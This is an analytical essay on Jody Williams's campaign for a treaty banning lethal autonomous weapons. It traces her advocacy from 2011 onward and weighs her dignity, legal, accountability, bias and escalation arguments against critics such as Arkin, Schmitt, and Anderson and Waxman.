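# Jody Williams's public case for a preemptive ban on lethal autonomous weapons

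## How Jody Williams came to campaign against autonomous weapons

Jody Williams is an American peace activist who was the founding coordinator of the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, the coalition with which she shared the 1997 Nobel Peace Prize. Since 2011 she has argued that governments should ban autonomous weapons by treaty before the weapons spread. Once activated, these weapons select and attack targets without further human intervention. The UN calls them "lethal autonomous weapons systems", while Williams and other campaigners call them "killer robots".

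The Nobel Women's Initiative's profile *Meet Jody Williams, Campaign to Stop Killer Robots* states that "Killer robots are not drones," though many people think of drones when they hear the phrase. A remotely piloted drone may fly thousands of miles from its operator, and may follow a preset route by itself, but a person watching a screen still chooses the target and fires the missile. The same aircraft becomes an autonomous weapon if sensors and software make that choice.

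Sources disagree about whether such weapons exist. In April 2016 sixteen governments, including those of the United States and Russia, told a UN meeting in Geneva that no such weapons existed, according to Mary Wareham's *Report on Activities* (2016), a campaigner's record of the week. *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, in Issues in Science and Technology, has since reported that they do exist and that some are in use in current conflicts. When the UN and the Red Cross jointly appealed for international rules in August 2026, they had not confirmed any use on the battlefield, according to PBS's *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules*. Part of this disagreement is surely about the word "autonomous", and an outsider can't easily tell from a drone's wreckage whether a person picked its target.

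Most of the legal argument concerns international humanitarian law, which limits how armies may fight. Two of its rules come up constantly: distinction, which requires attackers to tell combatants and military objects from civilians and civilian objects, and proportionality, which forbids attacks whose expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the expected military advantage. Most of the diplomacy has taken place under the Convention on Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose members meet in Geneva to prohibit or restrict particular weapons. They have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014, but they decide by consensus, so a single government can block a result. Williams works mainly through the Nobel Women's Initiative, which she and five other women laureates founded in January 2006 to use the prestige of the prize to support women working for peace and equality.

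### "Borderless Battlefield"

Williams came to the subject of autonomous weapons through the CIA's use of drones. *Borderless Battlefield* (Williams, 2011), an article in the International Journal of Intelligence Ethics, is mostly about who flew drones, whom they killed, and how little the American government would disclose about either. It covers fully autonomous weapons in about two pages and part of the conclusion.

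Williams begins with how fast drones had spread. Between fiscal years 2006 and 2010, the Pentagon's stock of drones grew from under 3,000 to more than 6,500, and its yearly budget for developing and buying them rose from $1.7 billion to $4.5 billion. Well over forty countries besides the United States and Israel were researching, making or buying them. Williams then distinguishes between two American programs. The military flew drones openly in the declared war zones of Afghanistan and Iraq, while the CIA flew them covertly, mostly over Pakistan, and did not disclose whom it targeted or killed.

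For Pakistan, she relies on the New America Foundation, a think tank that tallied strikes from press accounts. It counted 222 between 2004 and January 24, 2011. There were nine in the first four years, 33 in 2008, 53 in 2009 and 118 in 2010. The strikes killed between 1,374 and 2,189 people, of whom the press described 1,097 to 1,754 as militants. The foundation put the share of non-militants at 21 percent, though its ranges give about 20 percent.

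The other counts Williams cites differ widely. Two former soldiers, David Kilcullen and Andrew Exum, wrote in 2009 that drones had killed about 14 terrorist leaders in three years and, by Pakistani accounts, some 700 civilians, though they thought the true civilian toll was probably lower. An anonymous American official told the New York Times the same year that two years of strikes had killed 20 civilians and more than 400 fighters. Williams concludes that civilian casualties were clearly "extremely high". Estimates ranging from 20 to 700 over different periods can't establish that very precisely, though even the foundation's middle figures imply that several hundred of the dead were not militants. Her complaint about secrecy is better supported, because nobody outside the agency could check any of these numbers. She asks the government to publish its own.

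This part of the article relies heavily on the killing of Baitullah Mehsud, the head of the Pakistani Taliban. According to the press accounts Williams uses, the CIA needed about sixteen strikes to kill him, and those strikes killed between 207 and 321 other people. The last one, in August 2009, hit his father-in-law's house while an uncle was giving Mehsud an intravenous drip, and it also killed Mehsud's wife.

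Williams then turns to who was responsible for the killings. The CIA could decide to kill someone whose name it didn't know, based on a "pattern of life", meaning behavior observed from the air. According to a former CIA lawyer, President Bush delegated the authority to order a killing to the agency's head, who passed it down to the head of its Counterterrorist Center. Private contractors did much of the maintenance and weapons loading. Williams argues that most of this was illegal, because international law recognizes no right to kill without warning outside an armed conflict, and CIA staff aren't lawful combatants in one. She also reports the government's reply, from the State Department's legal adviser, that a state acting in legitimate self-defense or already in an armed conflict doesn't have to give its targets legal process before using lethal force.

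Williams then turns to the distance between killer and victim, describing an operator who drives to work, watches a house on another continent through a camera, destroys it and goes home to dinner. She draws on Dave Grossman, an army officer and the author of *On Killing*, for the idea that physical and emotional distance makes killing easier, and on the UN investigator Philip Alston for the worry about a "PlayStation mentality".

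Williams sees fully autonomous weapons as the end point of this trend. With no "man in the loop", nobody would be present to feel anything. She quotes two defense contractors who foresaw a robotic army that would have no fear and no feelings about the enemy, only its programming. She asks what law would control such a machine, and whether anyone would bring it before a military tribunal. Edward Barrett, an ethicist at the US Naval Academy, had told Congress that the moral hazards of unmanned systems called for efforts to "better inform and monitor" the people who make national security decisions. Williams thinks that advice fails once the weapon makes its own decisions, and she writes that "such weapons should be banned outright."

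Williams's argument is weak where it moves from drones to robots. In every strike she lists, a person decided to fire. Hundreds of civilian deaths are strong evidence against the CIA's rules and secrecy, but they're poor evidence that a machine would do worse, and a defender of autonomous weapons could blame them on human judgment. The point about distance is shaky too. Years later, in *Killer Robots*, an article for the Georgetown Journal of International Affairs, Williams wrote that the work deeply harms many drone pilots and that many of them quit, so distance evidently doesn't numb everyone. Her concern about responsibility applies best to robots. If the public couldn't learn who was accountable for a killing when an identifiable person had fired the missile, removing that person is unlikely to help.

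### From an article to a coalition

In VICE's *The Inevitabilities of Killer Robots*, Williams says that nine organizations met in New York in October 2012 and agreed to create a campaign. The launch announcement of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2013) dates the meeting to October 19 and puts the number of organizations represented at seven. Her number may come from the steering committee, which had nine members by the time of the launch.

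A month after New York, Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic published *Losing Humanity*, a report that called for a treaty banning fully autonomous weapons in advance. Williams discussed the issue on *Democracy Now!* with Steve Goose, who ran the arms division at Human Rights Watch. In Truthout's transcript, *Killer Robots*, she calls drones a precursor and says that she and others are already assembling a steering committee for a campaign like the one against landmines. Goose clarified a distinction that "Borderless Battlefield" had left unclear. He said his organization had criticized the Obama administration's drone strikes at length because of how people used drones, but it objected to fully autonomous weapons themselves. That objection is a much better reason for a ban than the casualty figures from Pakistan. Goose also said that most roboticists thought such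 weapons were ten to thirty years off, though some expected crude versions within a few years.

The campaign launched in London on April 23, 2013, the day after a conference of 60 people from 33 non-governmental organizations. It called for a treaty, backed by national laws, to ban the development, production and use of fully autonomous weapons. Wareham, of Human Rights Watch, became its first coordinator, and the Nobel Women's Initiative took one of the nine steering committee seats. Others went to British roboticist Noel Sharkey's group of scientists, the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, and to veterans of the landmine campaign such as Mines Action Canada. Williams was one of the principal spokespeople. She said that letting machines make life-or-death decisions on the battlefield "crosses a fundamental moral line".

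### Geneva, May 2014

Seven months later the CCW's member states agreed to hold talks, and no government opposed the decision. That is quick for arms diplomacy, though agreeing to talk commits a government to very little. The first meeting opened in Geneva on May 13, 2014.

Shortly beforehand, 20 Nobel Peace laureates published a joint statement in favor of a preemptive ban. The signatories were 14 people and six organizations, according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Time for international action on killer robots* (2014), and included Desmond Tutu, Lech Walesa, F.W. de Klerk, Muhammad Yunus and Amnesty International. In the full text, which Afri published as *Nobel Peace Laureates Call for Preemptive Ban on Autonomous Weapons*, the laureates call it "unconscionable" to develop machines that could kill people without human intervention. They acknowledge defenders' arguments that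 robots don't tire or panic, keep soldiers out of danger, and may end up cheaper than manned systems. But they object that such weapons would have difficulty complying with the laws of war and would lack compassion, that it is unclear whom to hold responsible for an unlawful killing, that war could become easier to start, and that an arms race is likely. They cite predictions of fully autonomous weapons within 20 to 30 years, or sooner.

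The laureates are an impressive group, but they were not independent of one another or of the campaign. Six of the 14 people, Williams included, belonged to the Nobel Women's Initiative, and one of the six organizations, the Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs, had co-founded the campaign. *Losing Humanity*, which the laureates cite, had already made nearly all the arguments. The statement is good evidence of how far Williams's network reached, but it offered little new to anyone who already doubted the arguments.

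Williams delivered the statement to the meeting itself. A photograph in AAR Japan's *Attending the experts' meeting in Switzerland* (2014) shows her seated beside that organization's president on the first day. Michael Møller (2014), in *Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons*, his opening remarks as acting director-general of the UN's Geneva office, credited the campaign with "crucial work" in bringing the weapons to the attention of states. He singled out the leadership of Williams and of Jayantha Dhanapala, a former UN disarmament chief who was president of Pugwash. He then urged delegates to take preemptive action and keep the final decision to end a life under human control, which was close to what the campaign wanted.

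Williams was less pleased with the program, because all 18 experts invited to brief the delegates on ethics, law and technology were men. She wrote about it in *Foreign Policy* that June, under the headline "Even Killer Robots Have a Gender Gap"; the full text is in the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Nobel laureates call for killer robots ban* (2014). Her complaint is about who counts as an expert; she says the weapons themselves are not a gendered issue. Officials had privately told several men from the campaign that "there were no suitable women", while the campaign was filling gender-balanced panels on the same topics at its own side events. Only Norway objected officially, citing Security Council resolution 1325, which urges states to bring more women into decisions on peace and security. The British group Article 36, another founder of the campaign, began collecting the names of men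 who would refuse to speak on all-male panels, and within days had more than three dozen.

After the protest, the panels included more women, who made up a third of the 30 presenters in 2015. For 2016, Wareham gives 42 percent of 34 speakers, but she also counts and names 12 women, which is 35 percent. By either figure, the largest increase came in the first year. Wareham credits the campaign, which had given the organizers a nine-page binder of women to consider, and a gender initiative that Møller began in 2015.

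### The later record

Williams kept returning to the UN. She wrote an editorial for the second CCW meeting's daily bulletin, *Killer robots are not "inevitable"* (Williams, 2015), attacking the idea that nobody can stop these weapons. On the opening day of the third meeting, in April 2016, she briefed UN correspondents with Sharkey and Wareham. The campaign's program of side events, *Transparency is Not Enough* (2016), lists her as the featured speaker at a last-day session on where the talks should go next. Around that time, she also gave an interview to the Indian news site Firstpost, headlined *'Machines can't make life & death decisions'*. By the end of the third meeting, 14 states supported a preemptive ban.

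The forecast time to deployment got shorter as the talks dragged on. In Berlin in March 2019, Williams and other activists warned that armies could deploy fully autonomous weapons in three to four years. Reuters' *Germany urged to champion global treaty to ban killer robots* (2019) reports that she pressed the German government to lead the effort, saying, "You cannot lead from the rear." That period has passed, and the UN and the Red Cross still could not confirm battlefield use in August 2026, so the forecast looks early, at least for weapons with full autonomy.

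That October she was in New York for a news conference at the UN, where a robot was also on display. An Associated Press story carried by Military Times quoted her as saying that autonomous weapons cross "a moral and ethical Rubicon". The campaign had grown from 51 organizations in 2014 to 130 groups in 60 countries. Liz O'Sullivan, who had quit the AI company Clarifai over a project that could have been used for such weapons, told the same reporters that anyone could already build a crude and unsafe version, which, if true, would make a ban less clearly preemptive.

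The Georgetown article came out in two parts. The second is undated, but the latest events it dates are from 2019, so it appeared that year or later. By then Williams could count 26 Nobel Peace laureates and thirty countries in favor of a ban. She had also lost patience with the CCW and expected a treaty to come from negotiations outside the UN. She also gave a TEDx talk on the subject sometime before April 2021, when Sibert (2021) wrote about it in *Learning From Jody Williams*.

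As of 2026, her latest known statement on these weapons is an interview with the German-based Faces of Peace Initiative, published in March 2021. According to Common Dreams, she named killer robots and the modernization of nuclear arsenals as the biggest threats to peace, and called killer robots "a devastating 'marriage' of artificial intelligence and weapons of war". The Nobel Women's Initiative still listed her among its laureates in 2025.

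The campaign continued with other speakers, under the shorter name Stop Killer Robots. In its *Ethical Considerations Statement* (2025), it told diplomats in New York that it had more than 270 member organizations and that weapons with "concerning levels of autonomy" were reportedly in use in Gaza and Ukraine. Its demand has also changed from the outright ban Williams wanted in 2011. In its statement to the *80th session of the United Nations General Assembly, First Committee* (2025), the campaign asked for a treaty to "prohibit and regulate" autonomous weapons.

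## Should a machine decide to kill? The moral and legal arguments

Williams gives four main reasons why a machine should never decide to kill a person. The Georgetown article contains all of them, and most recur in her interviews. As premises and conclusions, they look like this:

1. The dignity argument: a decision to kill a person calls for empathy and compassion. Machines have neither. So a machine that decides to kill someone violates that person's dignity.
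2. The legal argument: the laws of war require distinction and proportionality. Autonomous weapons can't meet either rule. So nobody can use them lawfully.
3. The accountability argument: justice requires that someone answer for a war crime. If an autonomous weapon commits one, no court can fairly blame the programmer, the manufacturer or the commander, and it can't try the machine. So the victims get no justice.
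4. The bias argument: people create the algorithms, and all people have biases. So the weapons will carry those biases into decisions about whom to kill.

The dignity argument would still apply to a machine that never made a mistake. The legal argument might not, and most of the bias argument would not. A flawless machine would also leave no crimes for anyone to answer for, but even a very good one would leave some, so accountability would remain a problem for a long time.

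An invented example helps separate the arguments. An army sends an autonomous drone to patrol a ridge and attack armed enemy fighters there. It finds five, four of whom are shooting at the army's troops. The fifth has dropped his rifle and is raising only one hand because his other arm is broken. The drone shoots all five. The four who were shooting were lawful targets, but the fifth was not, because the laws of war forbid attacking a person who is clearly surrendering. Lawyers call such a person *hors de combat*, or out of the fight.

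### Dignity

"A machine is not a moral anything," Williams told a UN news conference in 2019, as Military Times reported. In the Georgetown article, she writes that killing by machine violates the right to life and human dignity, because machines lack the empathy and compassion that ethical decisions in war require.

The moral argument combines two claims. The first is that compassion leads to better decisions. In her 2012 interview on *Democracy Now!*, Williams says that soldiers often consider other circumstances when they decide whether to kill, and that a robot probably couldn't. The second claim, the only one that would still apply to a flawless machine, is that something with no moral understanding shouldn't make the choice at all, even if it would choose exactly as a good soldier would.

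The claim about better decisions can be tested against evidence, and it faces a serious objection. In a clip played during the same interview, Tom Standage, the digital editor at The Economist, said that engineers could program robot soldiers not to rape or burn villages, and that the robots wouldn't feel anger in combat. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, develops the point in *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*. He names Human Rights Watch and two other founders of the campaign as opponents, but not Williams. His list of the causes of war crimes includes revenge for fallen comrades, dehumanizing names for the enemy, pressure for a high body count and pleasure in killing. A machine without compassion wouldn't have these motives either. Compassion surely saves some people in war, but nobody knows whether it saves more than anger and fear kill.

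Williams answered Standage by citing Sharkey, who thinks it ridiculous to expect machines to make such decisions, and then brought up compassion. Her answer supports a stronger argument than the one she made. The laws of war permit a soldier to shoot a lawful target, but they don't require it. If one of four fighters on a ridge looked about sixteen, a soldier might aim at someone else, while a machine that followed the law perfectly but had no other restraint would shoot him. Mercy of this kind goes beyond the law, so better legal compliance can't replace it. An army could program some of it, for instance by setting its drones to spare people who look very young, but it would have to anticipate each case.

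The claim that machines shouldn't choose at all implies that all five killings were wrong, including the four lawful ones, and that those four would still have been wrong if the drone had spared the fifth man. The campaign now bases this argument on data. Stop Killer Robots (2025) told diplomats that the weapons are an extreme form of "digital dehumanisation", because they sense a person as "a collection of data points" and can't recognize a human being as one. The philosopher Robert Sparrow is a useful ally for Williams because he concedes so much to the other side. In *Robots and respect*, he argues that the ethical case for autonomous targeting, at least in restricted settings, is stronger than critics have admitted. He still finds such targeting unethical because of the moral basis of the rule of distinction, regardless of how many people the weapons would kill.

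Critics can reply that the machine isn't really deciding. Michael Schmitt, a law professor at the US Naval War College, argued in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2013) that a fully autonomous system is "never completely human-free", since a designer or operator has to program it. He was answering *Losing Humanity*, not Williams. He expected operators to set the area the weapon could work in, and the weapon to attack only targets that met criteria fixed beforehand. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, took a similar view in its *Statement at United Nations CCW Expert Meeting on Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2016), calling weapons "tools in the hands of humans".

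On this view, a person decided that armed fighters on the ridge should die, and the drone carried out the decision much as an artillery shell would. Shells can't recognize anyone's humanity either, and gunners have long killed people they never saw. If dignity requires the killer to recognize the victim as a person, it rules out a good deal of ordinary warfare. Williams might accept that conclusion, though most governments would strongly object to it. In Democracy Now!'s *Nobel Peace Prize Laureate Launches Campaign to Stop Killer Robots*, a 2015 interview, she says she doesn't think there is such a thing as a just war.

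A defender of Williams could answer that a gunner chooses where and when to fire, while whoever launches the drone chooses a description and leaves the software to find people who fit it. The larger the area and the longer the flight, the less anyone has decided about any particular death. That seems right, but it makes the moral difference a matter of degree. It supports "meaningful human control", the campaign's standard that a person must really decide on targets and each attack, better than it supports a rule about machines as such. Even the American delegation accepted that people need some role. Meier (2016), in *U.S. Supports Continued Substantive Discussion of LAWS in the CCW*, preferred the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", arguing that people shape a weapon's behavior throughout its development and use, not just at the moment of attack.

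The dignity argument also has a legal form. The Martens Clause, a provision of the Geneva Conventions and other treaties, appeals to the "principles of humanity" and the "dictates of public conscience". In a 2015 article for the computing magazine Communications of the ACM, Human Rights Watch argues that autonomous weapons would probably fail both tests, and reports that most audiences viscerally dislike the idea. Williams cites a poll, commissioned by the campaign, in which 61 percent of respondents supported a ban. That is a clear majority but weak evidence of a dictate of public conscience, and some people might answer differently if pollsters told them that the machines would kill fewer civilians.

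### Distinction and proportionality

Williams made her strongest legal claim in 2016, when she told Firstpost that autonomous weapons "cannot possibly comply with the laws of war". The Georgetown article says, more cautiously, that machines would have difficulty reacting to unexpected changes in battle, which could lead to violations. Human Rights Watch (2024) is also cautious, calling compliance "highly uncertain". In *Beyond the Ban*, Trabucco and Heller use the term "techno-pessimists" for people who insist that the weapons will never be able to comply, a description that fit Williams in 2016.

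The strong claim is too broad because it covers every autonomous weapon in every setting. Schmitt distinguishes weapons that are unlawful in themselves, such as biological weapons, from lawful weapons used unlawfully, such as a rifle fired at a civilian. He accepts that some autonomous weapons might be unlawful in themselves but denies that all of them would be, and wants lawyers to judge them case by case.

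In *Law and Ethics for Autonomous Weapon Systems*, two other law professors, Kenneth Anderson of American University and Matthew Waxman of Columbia, point to settings where the rules are fairly easy to follow, such as missile defense, where machines shoot at machines, and attacks on submarines, which have few if any civilians nearby. (Williams had criticized Anderson in "Borderless Battlefield", but over CIA drones.) Anderson and Waxman think it's a mistake to begin with the hardest setting, such as infantry fighting in a town. An autonomous torpedo that sinks an enemy submarine kills people on its own and could well comply with both rules, so "cannot possibly" is false as a general claim.

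The ridge case is closer to what worries the campaign, and the legal argument is much stronger there. In 2012 Sharkey said a robot couldn't tell a little girl pointing an ice cream from someone pointing a rifle. Image recognition has improved so much since then that this is no longer a good example. Surrender is harder to recognize because the weapon has to infer what a person intends, perhaps through smoke and from an unfamiliar gesture, and some fighters fake surrender. Even Arkin, who is optimistic about these machines, counts recognizing people who are *hors de combat* among the "profound technological challenges" still to solve.

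Arkin argues from how badly soldiers behave, and he expects machines eventually to do better than people, though not perfectly. His best reason, which applies directly to the ridge, is that a robot doesn't have to protect itself. A soldier under fire from four men may shoot the fifth in case his surrender is a trick, but a drone can wait, because the army would lose only a drone if it were wrong. Arkin also expects machines to have better sensors and to avoid "scenario fulfillment", the tendency of people under stress to fit new information to what they already believe. He thinks this contributed to the USS Vincennes shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988. If such machines would save civilians, he says, there may be a moral duty to use them.

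Arkin (2015) would strictly limit autonomous weapons to specialized missions, such as clearing rooms, countering snipers or guarding a perimeter, in wars between states and alongside soldiers. He supports a moratorium until research settles whether the benefits are real, and says he isn't averse to a ban if they are not. His evidence was thin, consisting of a prototype that he had tested in simulation and described as "baby-steps".

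An army also might not use the drone patiently. Human Rights Watch, arguing the other side in the same magazine, warned that countries would be tempted to ignore limits on place or purpose in the heat of battle. Anderson and Waxman share some of this worry. They predict that someone will build and sell a weapon for urban fighting that shoots at whoever is shooting and perhaps can't take account of civilians, and they note that such weapons are much easier to make than lawful ones. This is a good argument for firm international rules, though they want shared standards built on existing law, not a ban. They take the same position in *Adapting the Law of Armed Conflict*, which they wrote with a former head of the Israeli military's international law department.

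Proportionality raises a different difficulty because it compares two unlike things, civilian harm and military advantage, and the advantage depends on how the battle is going. Anderson and Waxman imagine a system that fires on its own but asks for higher authorization when it expects civilian harm above a certain level. A commander would make the judgment in advance by setting that level, which works as long as the target stays equally valuable. If the enemy began to retreat an hour after launch, the limit could be far too high.

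The most common reply to the legal argument is that technology may improve. CNAS told the 2016 meeting that arguments for a ban based on current technology "make little sense", and suggested that sensors that help self-driving cars avoid pedestrians might help weapons avoid civilians. Anderson and Waxman write in The New Republic's *Armed Robots* that it would be morally wrong not to seek such gains. Schmitt and Thurnher (2013) warn that a ban could rule out weapons that harm fewer civilians. American officials had already made similar claims about drones. The State Department's legal adviser said advanced technology had made targeting "even more precise", which Williams disputed in 2011. Meier's opening statement in 2016 made no such claim about autonomous weapons.

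In the Georgetown article, Williams calls the appeal to future technology "diversionary" and attributes it to the states developing the weapons. Williams (2015) had similarly dismissed "academic and legal circumlocutions" in *Statement by Jody Williams, Nobel Peace Prize Laureate*, without naming a critic. She may well be right about the governments' motives, but that doesn't make the prediction false. Human Rights Watch gives a better answer. It argues that nobody can prove technology will or won't solve the problem, so states should act as a precaution. But precaution also counts against a ban if the weapons might save lives. AI has also advanced so far since 2016 that it is now much harder to say what machines will never recognize.

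In *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2025), a reply to the scholars Elke Schwarz and Neil Renic, among others, Kevin Jon Heller argues that an army may use an autonomous weapon in a given situation only if the weapon can follow the laws of war at least as well as people can. This test avoids predictions. On the ridge, it means asking whether drones shoot surrendering fighters more often than soldiers in the same position do. The question is sensible but hard to answer, because soldiers have every reason not to report shooting a man with his hand up, and armies have little reason to publish their drones' mistakes. Until someone has those figures, neither Heller's test nor Arkin's optimism can show that today's weapons are good enough to use near people who might surrender.

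### Who answers for the machine

In the 2015 *Democracy Now!* interview, Williams imagines a drone that decides by itself to blow up a room full of people. "Who is accountable?" she asks. She suggests the programmer or Lockheed Martin, and adds that nobody can put the drone on trial. But when the host asks who would control a swarm of such aircraft, Williams names the commander who decided to use it and pushed the buttons. She agrees that this control ends once the swarm is flying. Naming the commander is still a large concession, because a critic will say that the person who released the weapon is the obvious one to hold responsible.

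Because robots aren't moral agents, Arkin says a human must always bear responsibility for them, as for any other weapon, whether that human is a scientist, an industrialist, a policymaker, a commander or a soldier. Schmitt's description of people programming these weapons and limiting where they operate supports this view. So do the Pentagon rules he quotes, which require trained operators, understandable controls and clear procedures for switching functions on and off. Officers who understand a weapon better will find it harder to claim they didn't know what it would do.

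This works well for some versions of the ridge example. A prosecutor would have a decent case against a commander who knew that the drone couldn't recognize surrender and sent it anyway, or against a manufacturer that hid failed tests. But if the drone had passed careful tests, the commander had followed the instructions, and the weapon had failed only because nobody had thought to test a one-handed surrender, then probably nobody has committed a war crime, even though a man whom the law protected is dead. War crimes generally require intent or something close to it. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap. Human Rights Watch's report on it, *Mind the Gap*, explains why it would be difficult to hold anyone criminally or civilly accountable, according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Time to Move From Talk to Action on Killer Robots* (2015).

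As with the drone, courts usually punish nobody when a soldier honestly misreads a surrender. The soldier's government may owe compensation, and it would owe the same for the drone's mistake. But investigators can question a soldier and decide whether the mistake was honest, and soldiers who know this may take more care. With the drone, many people each have a small share of the responsibility and a good excuse.

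An army could reduce the problem by keeping detailed logs and naming an officer in advance to answer for the weapon's errors. But punishing that officer for something nobody could have foreseen would be unfair, and fairness is part of Williams's premise. Her claim is strongest as she states it in the Georgetown article, where she writes that securing justice would be extremely difficult, not impossible. Better technology would leave fewer victims, but as a weapon's mistakes become rarer, people have less reason to expect them, which makes it harder to blame anyone for those that remain.

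### Bias

Williams writes in the Georgetown article that people would program these weapons, not a neutral "superior intellect," and that no person is free of bias. She points to the known problems of facial recognition, which some autonomous weapons would probably use. Stop Killer Robots argued in 2025 that weapons that target people would reproduce sexism, racism and ableism from the data sets behind them. The argument about data is more accurate, because modern systems learn from examples and can pick up a bias that no programmer holds. For example, the developers of the drone on the ridge might have trained it on recordings of healthy soldiers raising both hands. That choice would have led to the death of the man with a broken arm, even though the developers meant no harm to wounded men.

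The obvious objection is that soldiers are biased too, sometimes murderously, and evidence that software is biased doesn't show that it is more biased than the soldier it replaces. Engineers can also test a program on thousands of cases and correct every copy, which no one can do with an army. But any bias they miss will also be in every copy, and armies rarely have good data about the people they are about to fight.

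Williams's premise is true, but it mostly supports a demand for testing. It also applies when a human approves the targets, since an officer working from a biased program's list may kill the same people. Of her four arguments, this is the weakest reason to ban autonomous weapons in particular.

### Moving between the arguments

Williams rarely keeps these arguments separate. In her answer to Standage, she went from what machines can't do to their lack of compassion, then to the danger of humans serving technology and how easily the United States would go to war. In the Firstpost interview, she began with the law, then turned to morality and the unpredictability of robot swarms.

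The legal argument is useful because it reaches people the dignity argument doesn't, since governments that don't share Williams's moral views have still accepted the laws of war. It is also strong when applied to current weapons. If a weapon can't yet recognize surrender, armies shouldn't use it against people who might surrender, even if engineers could solve the problem later.

Someone who hears that machines can't obey the law will reasonably conclude that a machine that could obey it would be acceptable, so every technical advance seems to weaken the case for a ban. Human Rights Watch (2018) dealt with this problem by ranking its reasons, telling the CCW that ethical and moral concerns "trump all". CNAS, though skeptical of bans based on current technology, raised the same issue when it asked what role people would still want in decisions to kill if they had all the technology they could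 imagine. Of her four arguments, Williams can fully answer that question only with the one about dignity.

But putting dignity first could mean more civilian deaths. Suppose soldiers would wrongly kill ten civilians in a certain kind of operation and drones would kill four. Anyone who thinks killing by machine is wrong in itself has to choose the soldiers and accept six more deaths, or say how many extra deaths would be too many. Williams doesn't address this choice in the Georgetown article or in these interviews. When Standage came close to raising it, she denied that machines could do what he described. That was a fair answer in 2012, but it becomes less convincing as the machines improve. She would do better to say openly that keeping the decision with people is worth some additional risk to civilians, and to say how much.

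## Would autonomous weapons make war easier and more dangerous?

Williams expects autonomous weapons to make leaders more willing to go to war, to interact in ways nobody can foresee, to be hacked, and to spread to more armies and then to the police. These predictions depend mostly on what governments would do with the weapons, so better sensors won't show whether she is right. Even a drone that never misread a surrender could do harm if having it led a government into a war it would otherwise have avoided.

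### Going to war more readily

Williams told Firstpost in 2016 that the threshold for war would fall once leaders no longer had to worry about "dead bodies coming to upset your public". Voters blame governments for dead soldiers, so a government loses less support over a war if it can send machines instead.

She also expects autonomy to remove the people who object. In the Georgetown article, she describes former drone pilots who spoke out against the American program. One called an operation he had joined "cowardly murder". Another learned after leaving that the strikes he took part in had killed 1,626 people. Some pilots quit and some talk to reporters. If autonomous drones replaced them, the public would lose a source of information and restraint.

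The best evidence for the prediction is the steep rise in CIA drone strikes in Pakistan that Williams described in 2011. The strikes put no pilots at risk, so the rise fits her argument, but it doesn't prove it, because the United States might otherwise have sent commandos or crewed aircraft. The rise also suggests that remotely piloted drones have already removed most of the restraint on using force. Full autonomy would remove the drone pilots' distress and let an army fly more aircraft than it has pilots for.

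Her argument as it stands would also count against body armor and battlefield surgery, which reduce soldiers' deaths too and which nobody wants to ban. And military deaths don't restrain every leader, as Russia's enormous losses in Ukraine show. Her prediction is most plausible for a democracy attacking a much weaker enemy that can't hit back.

### Two swarms

In Williams's most detailed scenario, two powers each own many kinds of autonomous weapons. As their conflict escalates, one commander sends a swarm of autonomous fighter jets carrying autonomous missiles, and the other responds in kind. Neither side knows how the other has programmed its swarm, since no army would tell its enemy. Each may have tested its own jets thoroughly, but never against the other side's. These unknowns make Williams "want to scream" when people talk about transparency and Article 36 reviews, the legal checks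 that states make of their own new weapons.

With autonomous weapons, fighting could become too fast for anyone, including commanders, to follow or stop. Williams quotes Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who led the Pentagon's AI center, predicting in 2019 that future combat would play out "in microseconds at times".

A hypothetical example shows why the secrecy matters. Suppose Blue's software fires 1.3 missiles for each one that Red fires, and Red's fires 0.7 for each of Blue's. Each full round multiplies the number of missiles fired by 1.3 × 0.7, or 0.91, so an opening salvo of 100 missiles shrinks to about 39 after ten rounds. If Red's figure is 0.9 instead, the multiplier is 1.17, and the salvo grows to about 480. Each commander knows only one of the two figures, so neither can tell whether the firing will die down or escalate. Real swarms would follow much more complicated rules and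 eventually run out of missiles, but their commanders would have the same problem.

Williams says least about the last step, in which the situation spirals out of control and perhaps leads to the use of nuclear weapons. For example, a swarm could destroy a radar in the enemy's nuclear warning system. The enemy's leaders couldn't tell whether the software had picked that radar by chance, and they might conclude that a nuclear attack was coming. People would still decide whether to use nuclear weapons, but they would have only minutes to do so and would be relying on bad information.

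Williams told Firstpost there is "absolutely no way to predict" what happens when swarms meet, which is too strong. Commanders have always fought enemies with secret plans, and an army can simulate many possible opponents. It can also program a swarm to break off after a certain number of losses, or to stay away from nuclear sites. But a swarm that breaks off is easier to beat, so each side would want the other to accept such limits first. That is a good reason for governments to agree on limits together, though not obviously for a complete ban. No public report describes a battle between two autonomous swarms, so for now the argument depends on reasoning rather than experience.

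### What armies already use

News reports apply the phrase "AI weapon" to very different systems. In the least autonomous ones, software finds or recommends a target and a person decides whether to attack. NPR's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'* (2026) reports that humans remotely control the AI-assisted weapons used in Gaza and Ukraine. Stop Killer Robots saw "concerning levels of autonomy" in the same two wars, but that phrase is too vague to establish that software alone chose anyone as a target in Gaza.

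Many drones in Ukraine do more, using machine vision to lock on to a target the operator has picked and steer the final stretch. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a Russian news site's summary of a New York Times investigation, reports that this was until recently the only large-scale use of machine vision. The software has also become better at finding targets. Martyshchenko's *«Знайшов – уразив. Уже без оператора»* (2026), a Radio Svoboda article whose title means "Found it, hit it. No operator anymore", quotes a Ukrainian fighter as saying that the AI can detect a target a kilometer away when the operator may not see it at all.

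An operator in that position may find it hard to disagree with the software. In UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* (August 2026), Andrew Hoskins, who studies AI and war at the University of Edinburgh, calls keeping a "human in the loop" nonsensical for this reason. He is right about the pressure to agree, but an operator with a working radio link can still refuse or call off an attack.

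In one account, Ukrainian forces launched ten quadcopters toward Russian positions near Bakhmut in about 2024 with no connection to an operator, so nobody could call them off. "Everything it sees will be killed," the drone engineer Alexander Kokhanovskyy told New Scientist. Operators later flew other drones over the area and found that the quadcopters had hit "a couple of soldiers" and a truck. UNITED24 Media notes that his statements are the only evidence for these deaths, and he works in the industry that makes such drones. Ukraine's defense ministry officially requires a person to verify targets.

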